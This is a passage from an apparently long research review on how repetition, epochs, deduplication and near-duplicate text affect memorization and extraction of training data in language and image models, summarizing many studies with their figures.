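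The number of exposures needed for memorization depends on the test, because picking the right answer takes much less stored information than reciting a passage. Given the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens began to reproduce the next 100 exactly only after the passage had been inserted about 16 times. Its loss was already measurably lower on passages inserted four times. When choosing between two paraphrases of a sentence, models also began to prefer the inserted one at four insertions. On three of the question sets, accuracy rose after a single insertion in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

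The biographies show how much the prompt matters when the number of exposures is fixed. Each gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random identifier. When a biography had been inserted 16 times, Wei and colleagues could recover a missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model almost every time if they supplied most of the others. They succeeded much less often with only the name. They never recovered the random identifier from the name alone, even though the model could generate it from the full preceding text.

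They also trained models on biographies that another model had reworded, so that each repetition stated the same facts in different sentences. When the prompt included all the other details, the larger model picked the missing one from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% after exact repetition. But when the prompt gave only the name, and there had been many repetitions, it did better after training on the reworded versions than after exact repetition. Models trained on reworded test questions, however, did no better than chance on the originals.

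### Dilution and timing

For the same number of insertions, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. The added texts made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, where repetitions were about five times as far apart. Memorization therefore depends on the size of the corpus as well as the number of exposures.

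Dilution works only if the extra text contains no further copies of the passage. Wei and colleagues kept the number of insertions fixed while the corpus grew, but a developer who crawls five times as much of the web will probably also collect more copies of popular passages. Dilution therefore mostly reduces memorization of rare text.

When the exposures occur during training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, adding the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization on these tests, even of texts inserted 256 times. Checkpoints saved during training showed that memorization rose as the texts appeared, peaked after the last insertion and then faded. Adding the texts only in the last quarter produced more memorization than spreading them over the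 whole run.

Other evidence on timing seems to conflict with this. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorized sequences through the training of Pythia-1B, an open model with public checkpoints, and found that much of the memorization happened early. But they sampled from sequences already known to be memorized, which would leave out any that the model learned early and then forgot. Repeated text can also keep appearing after the model first learns it, and Wei and colleagues prevented this in their early-only runs.

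*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models from Switzerland, describes a possible effect opposite to Wei and colleagues' result. Book passages introduced during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorized than those introduced between 9 and 12 trillion. However, the developers trained these models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective to prevent verbatim memorization. Even after 128 exposures, the models' output overlapped with the real passages no more than it did for unseen text. The timing effect is therefore a small difference among passages that the models could not recite, and Wei and colleagues' controlled runs are better evidence for ordinary training.

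### Repetition in a different order

A model can see the same text in different forms across repetitions. In fill-in-the-middle training, the developer cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle to the end, with markers between the parts. The model learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides. This training is common for models that write code, since programmers often insert lines into existing files.

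von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared this with ordinary left-to-right training. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, of which some 5% came from books. Each book excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times. In the fill-in-the-middle data, every repetition of an excerpt was cut at different points. The two models performed almost equally on standard benchmarks.

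To test memorization, they gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. Of roughly 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. As repetitions increased, extraction from the left-to-right model rose quickly and then levelled off, much like Carlini and colleagues' logarithmic curve. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model rose roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, and by 128 repetitions it was slightly higher than from the left-to-right model.

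von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that repeating an excerpt in one fixed order strengthens the same long continuation each time, while varied cuts spread the learning over many shorter pieces. Longer targets favoured the left-to-right model, in line with this explanation. The comparison has a built-in asymmetry, because the fill-in-the-middle model had trained on the books only in rearranged form, and the main test used ordinary order.

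They therefore also tested that model in its own format, with text on both sides of the gap. The model relied mainly on the text before the gap. Replacing that text with an unrelated passage almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after the gap reduced it less. Fill-in-the-middle training delays exact copying at low counts, but it doesn't remove the effect of repetition.

### Epochs count as repetition

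Deduplication reduces a model's exposures to an item only by removing copies, and each extra epoch adds exposures to the copies that remain. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often their 117-million-parameter model generated strings from its training data, regardless of how many times each string appeared in the data.

Doubling the copies would have an eightfold effect under the cube relation, so an extra epoch appears to do less than an extra copy. One likely reason is that comparing copy counts involves different texts, while adding epochs increases exposures to the same texts. A string with many exact copies probably also has many near-copies, which the count leaves out, and it may be easier to predict. The cube relation may therefore overstate the effect of repetition alone.

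Extra epochs can partly cancel the benefit of deduplication. Removing near-duplicates from FineWeb-Edu left about a sixth of its tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on the original number of tokens could go through the smaller set about six times. A page with six copies would have six exposures either way, but a page with no duplicates would go from one exposure to six.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset, often involves many epochs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on long worked solutions to problems. The share of training tokens that the models predicted correctly depended mainly on the number of epochs, and after 16 epochs it was nearly perfect with either 200 or 3,200 different examples. This is a weaker test of memorization than generating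 a whole solution from its opening, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so one error doesn't lead to others. Deduplication would not prevent this repetition, since the examples are all different. Developers also have a reason to repeat examples, because in the same experiments more epochs on fewer examples produced better models for a fixed number of training steps.

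### Predicting what fine-tuning will memorize

Models can also memorize text from a single epoch of fine-tuning, at rates that vary greatly between datasets. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned three model families for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. They then ran the usual extraction test with 50 tokens of context, excluding sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. Pythia-1.4B memorized 0.015% of sequences from general web text and 4.6% of those from the emails of the energy company Enron.

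They also built a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using measurements from the model before fine-tuning. These included the sequence's compressibility, its loss, and how far the loss fell after one training step on that sequence alone. They trained the classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run. In most settings, it had at least a 90% chance of ranking a memorized sequence above one that wasn't memorized.

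Borkar and colleagues removed exact and near-duplicates from the classifier's data so that it could not succeed just by recognizing repeated sequences. They left duplicates in the fine-tuning set, so the results don't show how much a model would memorize from a fully deduplicated set. The results do suggest that repetition remained important. Among sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn, the memorized ones usually shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others.

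Predictions were most useful where memorization was rare. In new web text, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk included 95% of those that Pythia memorized, but in chatbot conversations the top 1% included only 7%. Removing the riskiest 10% of sequences before fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its memorization rate on code from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. Across Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, memorization again rose with size, and a tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate by between 2.5 and 6.8, depending on the dataset.

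The Enron emails also contain repeated strings too short for ordinary deduplication to remove. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) fine-tuned a model for three epochs on 10,000 of these emails, which contained 24,480 different email addresses. The most common address occurred 879 times in the emails, so the model was trained on it 2,637 times over the three epochs. The researchers prompted the model with 16,000 openings from ordinary web pages and searched its output for Enron addresses. On average across 30 checkpoints, the output contained about 75 of the addresses (0.308%).

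As a baseline, Joshi and Smith used a version of deduplication designed for addresses, which deleted email headers containing repeated addresses but kept the messages. The memorization rate fell to 0.084%, or about 21 addresses. This is a 73% drop, although the paper's summary gives 69%. Their preferred method kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced later ones with invented addresses, which reduced the rate to 0.049%. Some of the remaining matches may be guesses, since company addresses often combine a first and last name in a standard way. Deduplication also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 24%, compared with 6% for masking.

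### One record, five epochs

Suppose a company removes all the duplicates from its 20,000 customer letters and fine-tunes a model on the rest for five epochs. One letter contains an account number that occurs nowhere else. Deduplication doesn't remove this letter, because there is only one copy, but the model is still exposed to it five times, once per epoch.

Kandpal and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how repeated epochs affect unprompted copying. Five epochs is about 2.3 doublings, so if each doubling triples the rate, the model will produce text from the letter about 13 times as often as after one epoch. If the five exposures worked like five copies on the web, the cube relation would make it 125 times as often. Either way, the rate for a single copy is very low, so the model may still almost never produce the letter unprompted.

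The risk is greater if someone has the opening of the letter and asks the model to continue it. In Wei and colleagues' models, four insertions lowered the loss measurably in some tests and exact copying began at 16, so five exposures would fall between the two. But those results come from pretraining, where a 1,000-character passage inserted four times made up about one part in 100 million of even the smaller training set. The letter is far less diluted, at about one part in 20,000 of the company's data. It also appears at the end of training, with no later text to make the model forget it. Five exposures in fine-tuning could therefore have a larger effect than five in pretraining, although fine-tuning often uses smaller weight updates, which would reduce the effect.

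Training for one epoch instead of five would cut the letter's exposures from five to one, but running deduplication again would not help. If the company later fine-tunes the five-epoch model for another five epochs on an updated archive that still includes the letter, the total will rise to ten, even though neither dataset contains a duplicate.

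## What happens to copying when a model is retrained on deduplicated data

If models reproduce repeated text much more readily than text that occurs once, a model trained on deduplicated data should copy less. The direct test is to train the same kind of model twice, once on the original data and once on the deduplicated version. Few teams can afford this for a large model. The main comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and used language models of at most 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Wei and colleagues' 2026 experiments, described in the previous section, are newer and better controlled, but they added copies to the data, so they don't show how well a real deduplication program works.

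Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 3 to 21 in models trained on C4, depending on the measure, but it made almost no difference in the Pythia models.

### Three models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model went through its own dataset about twice. They generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from each model without a prompt, using top-*k* sampling with *k* = 50. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token string that occurs word for word in the training data.

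| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | Copied tokens after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, removing near-duplicates reduced copying by a factor of 10, and removing repeated passages reduced it by a factor of 14. After two epochs, the factors were 6 and 9. The deduplicated models copied more after the second epoch than after the first, as expected from the extra exposures, while the original model copied less, which the paper does not explain. Lee and colleagues trained only one model of this size on each dataset, so some of the change between epochs may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap between the original and deduplicated models.

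The near-duplicate documents made up only 3% of C4, so a small part of the dataset caused most of the unprompted copying. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs from the original version, so the experiment compares light deduplication with thorough deduplication. Lee and colleagues found a similar rate of copying in GROVER, a news-writing model trained on RealNews, which is also only lightly deduplicated. About 1.38% of the tokens in GROVER's published output came from copied 50-token strings.

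Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. They counted a continuation as a copy if its edit similarity to the original text was above 0.8. For training documents that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 copied the continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data still copied more often from these documents than from documents that had always been unique. They suggest that stricter deduplication may be necessary to eliminate memorization.

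### The same models under other tests

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each of two of these models, the original and the one trained without repeated passages. They counted how many different 400-character strings from the training data appeared in the output. They chose such long strings because Lee and colleagues had removed only repeats of 50 tokens or more, so shorter strings could still have many copies. The original model produced 1,427,212 of the strings and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, 21 times fewer. Each string counted only once, so the drop does not just reflect the original model repeating a few popular advertisements.

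In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on all three models and sorted the results by how many copies each sequence had in the original C4. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the original model completed 3.6% word for word, and the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%. Deduplication reduced copying for sequences with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more. Even after deduplication, sequences with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer.

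If deduplication had left exactly one copy of everything, the number of copies in the original data would no longer affect how often a sequence appeared in training. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the program missed some copies, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to define duplicates narrowly. The content of the sequences may also have contributed, since heavily repeated text is often easy to predict.

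Copying thus fell by a factor of 3, about 10 or 21 between the same two models, depending on the test. The smallest reduction comes from the only test that prompted the models with the exact openings of training passages. This fits the pattern in the previous section, where extra copies affected prompted extraction less than unprompted copying.

Kandpal and colleagues also examined whether an attacker could tell which parts of a model's output were copies. They tested three membership scores on 25,000 copied strings and 25,000 new ones from each model's output. Each score compares the model's perplexity on a string with some measure of how predictable the string is in general. The first uses the string's compressed size, the second uses the model's perplexity on the same string in lower case, and the third uses the perplexity of another model, the smallest version of GPT-2. The table shows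 the probability that a copied string gets a score more indicative of copying than a new string does, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Original model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication weakened the first two scores but had almost no effect on the third, the reference score. Kandpal and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the few strings the deduplicated model still copies are unusual in a way that makes them easy to recognize. The two models copied different strings, so the test was not equally hard for both. The other is that the reference score approximates counterfactual memorization, using GPT-2 in place of a model that never trained on the string, and that this kind of memorization depends less on repetition. Scoring one fixed set of strings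 with both models would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, an attacker would find far fewer copies in the deduplicated model's output but could still identify them fairly reliably.

### The Pythia models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a set of models that looks ideal for this question. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version, which they made by running MinHash on whole documents with a similarity threshold of 0.87. This reduced the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

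Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted models with the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the full Pile did so for 1.62% of its sequences. Models trained on deduplicated data did so for only a slightly smaller share of theirs. Even this small drop may overstate the benefit. They tested each model on its own training data, so a memorized passage with 100 copies in the full Pile can count up to 100 times. Deduplication removes most of those copies from the test, which should lower the share even if the model reproduces each passage as well as before.

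In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested two of the model sizes as an outsider might. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the output for 50-token strings from the training data. They excluded strings with little information, such as repeated whitespace and lists of numbers.

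| Model | Copied share of output | Different copied strings found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that deduplication slightly reduced the total amount of text that can be extracted but increased the rate at which the models emit it. The rate rose by 28% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger. The evidence for a lower total is very weak. The estimated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and by 190 strings out of nearly 6.8 million for the larger, but the number of different strings they found rose by about 3% for both models.

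The estimate is also rough. It uses the Good-Turing method, which infers how likely the next string is to be new from how often each string has appeared so far. Nasr and colleagues show that this estimate is far too low when the sample is small. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, a billion tokens of output gave an estimate of 3.6 million strings, but they later extracted more than 30 million by generating 500 times as much text. A 5% difference between two such estimates therefore means little. On this test, deduplicating the Pile did not reliably reduce copying.

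### Why the results differ

The extra training is one possible explanation. Biderman and Schoelkopf's team trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the dataset's size. The standard models therefore saw about 90% of the Pile once, while the deduplicated models went through their smaller dataset about 1.45 times. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the extra exposure may have offset the benefit of deduplication. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), a study of repetition in language models, does not treat a pair of standard and deduplicated Pythia models as a clean comparison, because the second pass brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

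The effect on a text depends on what kind of duplicates it has. The table gives the average number of exposures for three hypothetical cases, assuming that MinHash catches every copy of a whole document and keeps every file whose only overlap with others is a shared licence.

| Text | Standard models | Deduplicated models |
|---|---|---|
| Document with no duplicates | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Document with ten copies | 9 | 1.45 |
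| Licence in 1,000 otherwise different files | 900 | 1,450 |

After deduplication, the document with ten copies has fewer exposures, and the other two have about 60% more. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that doubling the epochs triples the rate of copying. By that estimate, a model would generate a text with 60% more exposures about twice as often. This could explain why the deduplicated Pythia models emitted more copied text, which Nasr and colleagues leave for future research to explain.

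Extra epochs are probably not the whole explanation, however. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the original model copied 1.926% of its tokens after one epoch. The model trained without near-duplicates copied 0.264%, about a seventh as much, even though it trained for two epochs. In the Pythia comparison, the original model copied only 1.6 times as much as the deduplicated one.

Nasr and colleagues blame the coarseness of the deduplication, which removed whole documents but left passages repeated across otherwise different ones. One difficulty with this explanation is that Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate removal also worked on whole documents, yet it reduced copying tenfold.

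Differences between the two datasets may explain the discrepancy. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs and discarded pages of code, so much of the remaining repetition was in templated web pages, which MinHash is good at finding. The Pile contains a lot of code, and many source files begin with the same licence. Carlini and colleagues found that the sequences all sizes of GPT-Neo had memorized from the Pile were mostly unconventional text, such as code snippets and open-source licences. Removing whole duplicate documents would remove little of this repetition. This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require training a model on the Pile after removing repeated passages.

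The tests also measure different things. Lee and colleagues checked about 200,000 samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model and found that more than 5% of the tokens were in strings copied from the Pile. Nasr and colleagues tested the same model and reported 0.16%. The training data was also the same, so this thirtyfold gap comes entirely from the methods. Part of it may arise because Nasr and colleagues filtered out uninformative strings. If deduplication mostly stops models from generating templates and lists, Lee and colleagues' test would show a large benefit that Nasr and colleagues' test would mostly not detect.

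The studies also differ in what they held constant. Lee and colleagues kept the number of epochs the same, so their deduplicated models trained on less text. The Pythia team kept the number of tokens the same, so its deduplicated models repeated more of their training text. A developer who deduplicates a dataset faces the same choice. Replacing the removed duplicates with new documents, or training for less time, avoids extra repetition of text that was already unique.

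Researchers can use the Pythia models to measure how much the extra epochs contributed. The Pythia team saved a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens and notes that researchers can compare the deduplicated models just before and just after their second pass begins. Comparing how much the deduplicated models copy at the end of their first pass with how much the standard models copy at the same point in training would remove most of this problem.

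In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, which were trained on deduplicated data that overlaps with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of sequences from the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. Careful data preparation may have reduced memorization, or models may simply memorize different things when the dataset changes slightly. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to OPT's training data.

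Nasr and colleagues suggest instead that OPT memorized little because its training was short. In their tests, copied strings made up 0.094% of the output of a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and 0.548% of the output of the similarly sized standard Pythia model. Short training may partly explain OPT's low rate, but it doesn't explain this gap, because the Pythia team deliberately matched OPT's number of training tokens. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to deduplication without a second OPT model trained on data that still contains its duplicates.

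### Image generators

Deduplication has most completely prevented copying in an image model. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. Earlier internal versions sometimes reproduced training images exactly. To study this, OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training set, ranked the results by their similarity to the original images, and checked the closest matches by hand. A few hundred were copies. Almost all of these were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, one drawing of a clock appeared in many versions, each showing a different time.

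OpenAI then used a neural network to find groups of similar images and kept one image from each group. To limit the search, the company sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and compared only those in the same cluster, as SemDeDup does for text. On a small test set, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Using five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%, because two similar images separated in one clustering are often grouped together in another.

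Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, with the same settings, and repeated the test with the 50,000 captions. The second model did not reproduce the matching training image for any caption. OpenAI also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image that belonged to another caption, and found no copies.

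A result of zero in 50,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.006%. The test also appears to have generated only one image per caption, so it could easily miss an image that the model reproduces once in a hundred attempts. Still, the rate before deduplication was a few hundred in 50,000, so the improvement was large.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched more persistently for copied images. Diffusion models, which include DALL·E 2, learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The researchers took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated images from the training set of Stable Diffusion, an open model, and generated 500 images from each caption. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated this as a sign that the model was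 reproducing a training image. They confirmed 107 near-copies, more than half of them photographs of recognizable people.

Most of the copied images had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. The researchers had chosen captions of duplicated images, so this doesn't show that the model memorizes only duplicated images.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports a direct test of deduplication on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 very small pictures of animals and vehicles. Models trained on the original collection reproduced 1,280 of the pictures in about a million attempts. The researchers then removed 5,275 pictures that were too similar to others, trained again, and found 986 copies, a reduction of 23%. The comparison may not be exact, because the 1,280 copies came from 16 models, each trained on a random half of the collection, while the paper describes the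 deduplicated run as a single model.

The small size of the collection helps explain the modest result. Training goes through the 50,000 pictures many times, so even a picture with no duplicates is repeated often. OpenAI's dataset was thousands of times larger, and every copied image OpenAI found had near-duplicates in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect deduplication to work much better for models trained on large datasets, where they saw a stronger link between duplication and copying.

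Some pictures seem to be easier to memorize than others, regardless of the type of model. Researchers compared 1,280 pictures that diffusion models had copied with 361 copied by a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator that works differently. The two sets shared 244 pictures, when about 10 would be expected by chance. Deduplication doesn't remove the cause unless these pictures were memorized because they had duplicates.

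Counting the training images that a model reproduces can also miss much of what it retains. On CIFAR-10, membership inference correctly identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, although the models reproduced only 2.5% of the dataset. In another experiment, the researchers added images of random noise to the training data. In some cases, inserting an image twice was enough for the model's loss to reveal it as clearly as the test could measure.

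The strongest evidence that deduplication has limits for images comes from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues identified unusual training images by the average distance between each image's embedding and those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours. They tried to extract the 500 most unusual images from Imagen and succeeded with three (0.6%), which deduplication would not have removed because each appeared only once in the training data. They also extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images (2.3%). From Stable Diffusion, they extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual images. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

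## The repeated text that deduplication leaves behind

After deduplication, a passage with no other exact copies can still have many near-copies in the training data. One website may have changed a name, another may have dropped a sentence, and a scanner may have misread a few letters. Lee and colleagues' deduplicated models still copied more from documents that had originally had duplicates. This suggests that models also learn from near-copies, and later experiments measured how much.

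### What a near-copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, studied this with artificial passages of 100 tokens. In their first experiments, they added ten versions of each passage to a model's training data, the original and nine with some tokens replaced. They then ran a membership test on the original. The table gives the probability that the test ranks a passage from the training data above a passage they left out, where 0.5 is chance.

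| Versions in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Original and nine versions with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| Original and nine versions with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| Original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

With four tokens replaced, the nine altered versions had almost the same effect as nine exact copies. Even with 32 tokens replaced, the score was well above that for a single copy.

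Four changes to a passage are enough to make a search for repeated 50-token strings miss it. If one change falls in each quarter of the passage, the longest possible unchanged stretch is 48 tokens (between changes at tokens 1 and 50), so no two versions share a 50-token string. Spreading the changes this way barely affected the test, which gave a score of 0.86. If the four changes fall at random, an altered version still shares 50 consecutive tokens with the original about 29% of the time.

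These versions are too altered for the other method to catch, and MinHash would catch them only if the documents around them also matched, because the passage is a small part of its page. If the original and an altered version appear in two otherwise different pages of 800 words, the pages have a Jaccard index of only about 0.05 (counting each token as a word).

In later experiments, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much one near-copy counts relative to an exact copy. They further trained four existing models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 100 public-domain books into which they had inserted the passages. They also trained models on one to ten exact copies of each passage, so they could work out how many exact copies would produce the same test score as a given set of near-copies.

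A near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half its tokens replaced, it still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. A passage with one exact copy and nine near-copies that each have 10 tokens replaced is therefore memorized about as well as a passage with six or seven exact copies. A program that removes only exact repeats would almost always treat the first passage as unique.

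Inserting words disrupted learning even less. When the researchers put one random token after every 20 tokens of the passage, each altered copy counted as 0.83 of an exact copy. With ten random tokens in each gap, it counted as 0.70. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data reduced the figure to 0.48, so the models must have connected the pieces across the gaps as well as learning each one. Changing the order of the tokens disrupted learning more than inserting new ones. Reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs reduced the figure to about 0.53.

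### Shared words matter more than shared meaning

Paraphrases contributed less to memorization than versions with random errors. Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the passages, and each paraphrase counted as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. The paraphrases that kept the most four-token strings from the original counted most. A version with 15 tokens replaced at random counted as 0.43, even though the replacements damage the meaning.

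By this measure, semantic deduplication targets the wrong kind of similarity for a developer who mainly wants to prevent verbatim copying. It is more relevant to private facts, because models in Wei and colleagues' experiments learned biographical details even when every repetition used different sentences. A paraphrase can therefore help a model learn someone's birthplace even if it does little to help the model recite a page.

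These experiments used small models and very concentrated repetition. The books contained only 8.8 million tokens, so ten versions of a passage made up more than one part in 10,000 of the data, far more than a typical web passage would. Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning. However, the estimates varied little between the four models, and near-copies increased approximate extraction about as much as they increased membership scores.

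### How many near-copies real datasets contain

To see how common near-copies are, the researchers searched the Pile, except for the parts withdrawn over copyright. They sampled 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred between 32 and about 1,000 times. Almost 30% also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced, and almost 15% had one with a single token replaced. For a tenth of the sequences, these near-copies outnumbered the exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that had exact copies and did not look for insertions or deletions.

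These near-copies are another reason to think that Kandpal and colleagues' cube relation overstates the effect of exact copies. If it does, deleting only the exact copies would reduce a model's copying of its training text by less than the relation predicts.

Shilov and colleagues then examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, cutting almost half of the original bytes. It still contained more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies, searched 5% of the dataset for variants, and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

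Removing repeated 50-token strings would eliminate most of the closest variants but leave many others. The researchers estimate that about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence would remain, and about 6,000 within 30. In the experiments with inserted passages, each near-copy at these distances counted as more than 0.3 of an exact copy. If their effects added up, 2,500 of them would equal at least 750 exact copies. That is a large extrapolation, since the experiments never used more than ten versions of a passage. The sample also consisted entirely of heavily repeated text, so it doesn't show that ordinary pages would keep thousands of near-copies.

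A lower threshold would catch more of these variants, but even a 20-token threshold would leave thousands of near-copies within 20 to 50 edits. It would also delete many ordinary phrases and break up the documents around them. Comparing passages by edit distance would be more precise but far too slow.

### Completing text after its removal

Deduplication normally keeps one copy of a text. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes every exact copy. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

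The new models completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter string with one of the sequences. Even when the filter deleted any stretch with five consecutive matching tokens, the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested the same effect on a larger dataset. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact occurrence of 1,000 sequences. The new model completed 74.4% of them. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on which sequences the researchers chose. The experiment changed about 1.1 billion training tokens, or more than a million per sequence, so these texts must have been heavily repeated. Many were licences and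 other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

One explanation is that the models learned the sequences from near-copies. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few of the sequences that survived the exact filter, and found near-duplicates of every one. The search took too much computation to run on all the sequences, but these findings and the results on altered passages make near-copies the likely source of most of the 40%.

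Generalization explains more of the sequences that remained under the strictest filter. They were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the particular text. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on different data, could also complete a larger share of them. Predictable text is also more likely to pass because a 25-token continuation is half the length used in the standard extraction test. Liu and colleagues found no case where a model composed an unpredictable passage without similar text to draw on.

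Liu and colleagues blame the definition of membership, which counts a text as absent if it has no exact match, even if many slightly altered versions are present. They demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning models on altered versions of new texts, including a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. In each version, they replaced many tokens at random, with the changes in different places from version to version. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts word for word from versions with about half the tokens replaced. Training on separate 25-token pieces of a text mostly failed to teach a model to complete it, so a model seems to need versions that preserve some connections between distant parts of the text.

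These explanations are compatible, since a model can memorize a text from near-copies even when the text is absent under the dataset's definition of membership. The distinction between memory and generalization matters more in practice. Continuing a list of Roman numerals harms nobody, but reproducing a private letter from three slightly different copies is a leak, even if the filter recorded the letter as absent. Liu and colleagues argued in a conference talk on the work that the definition of membership should match the consequences people care about. For privacy, this would mean searching for names, numbers and close variants of sensitive passages.

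When a filter leaves near-copies in place, researchers who study rare text may also wrongly conclude that a model memorized a templated page from a single exposure.

### Books

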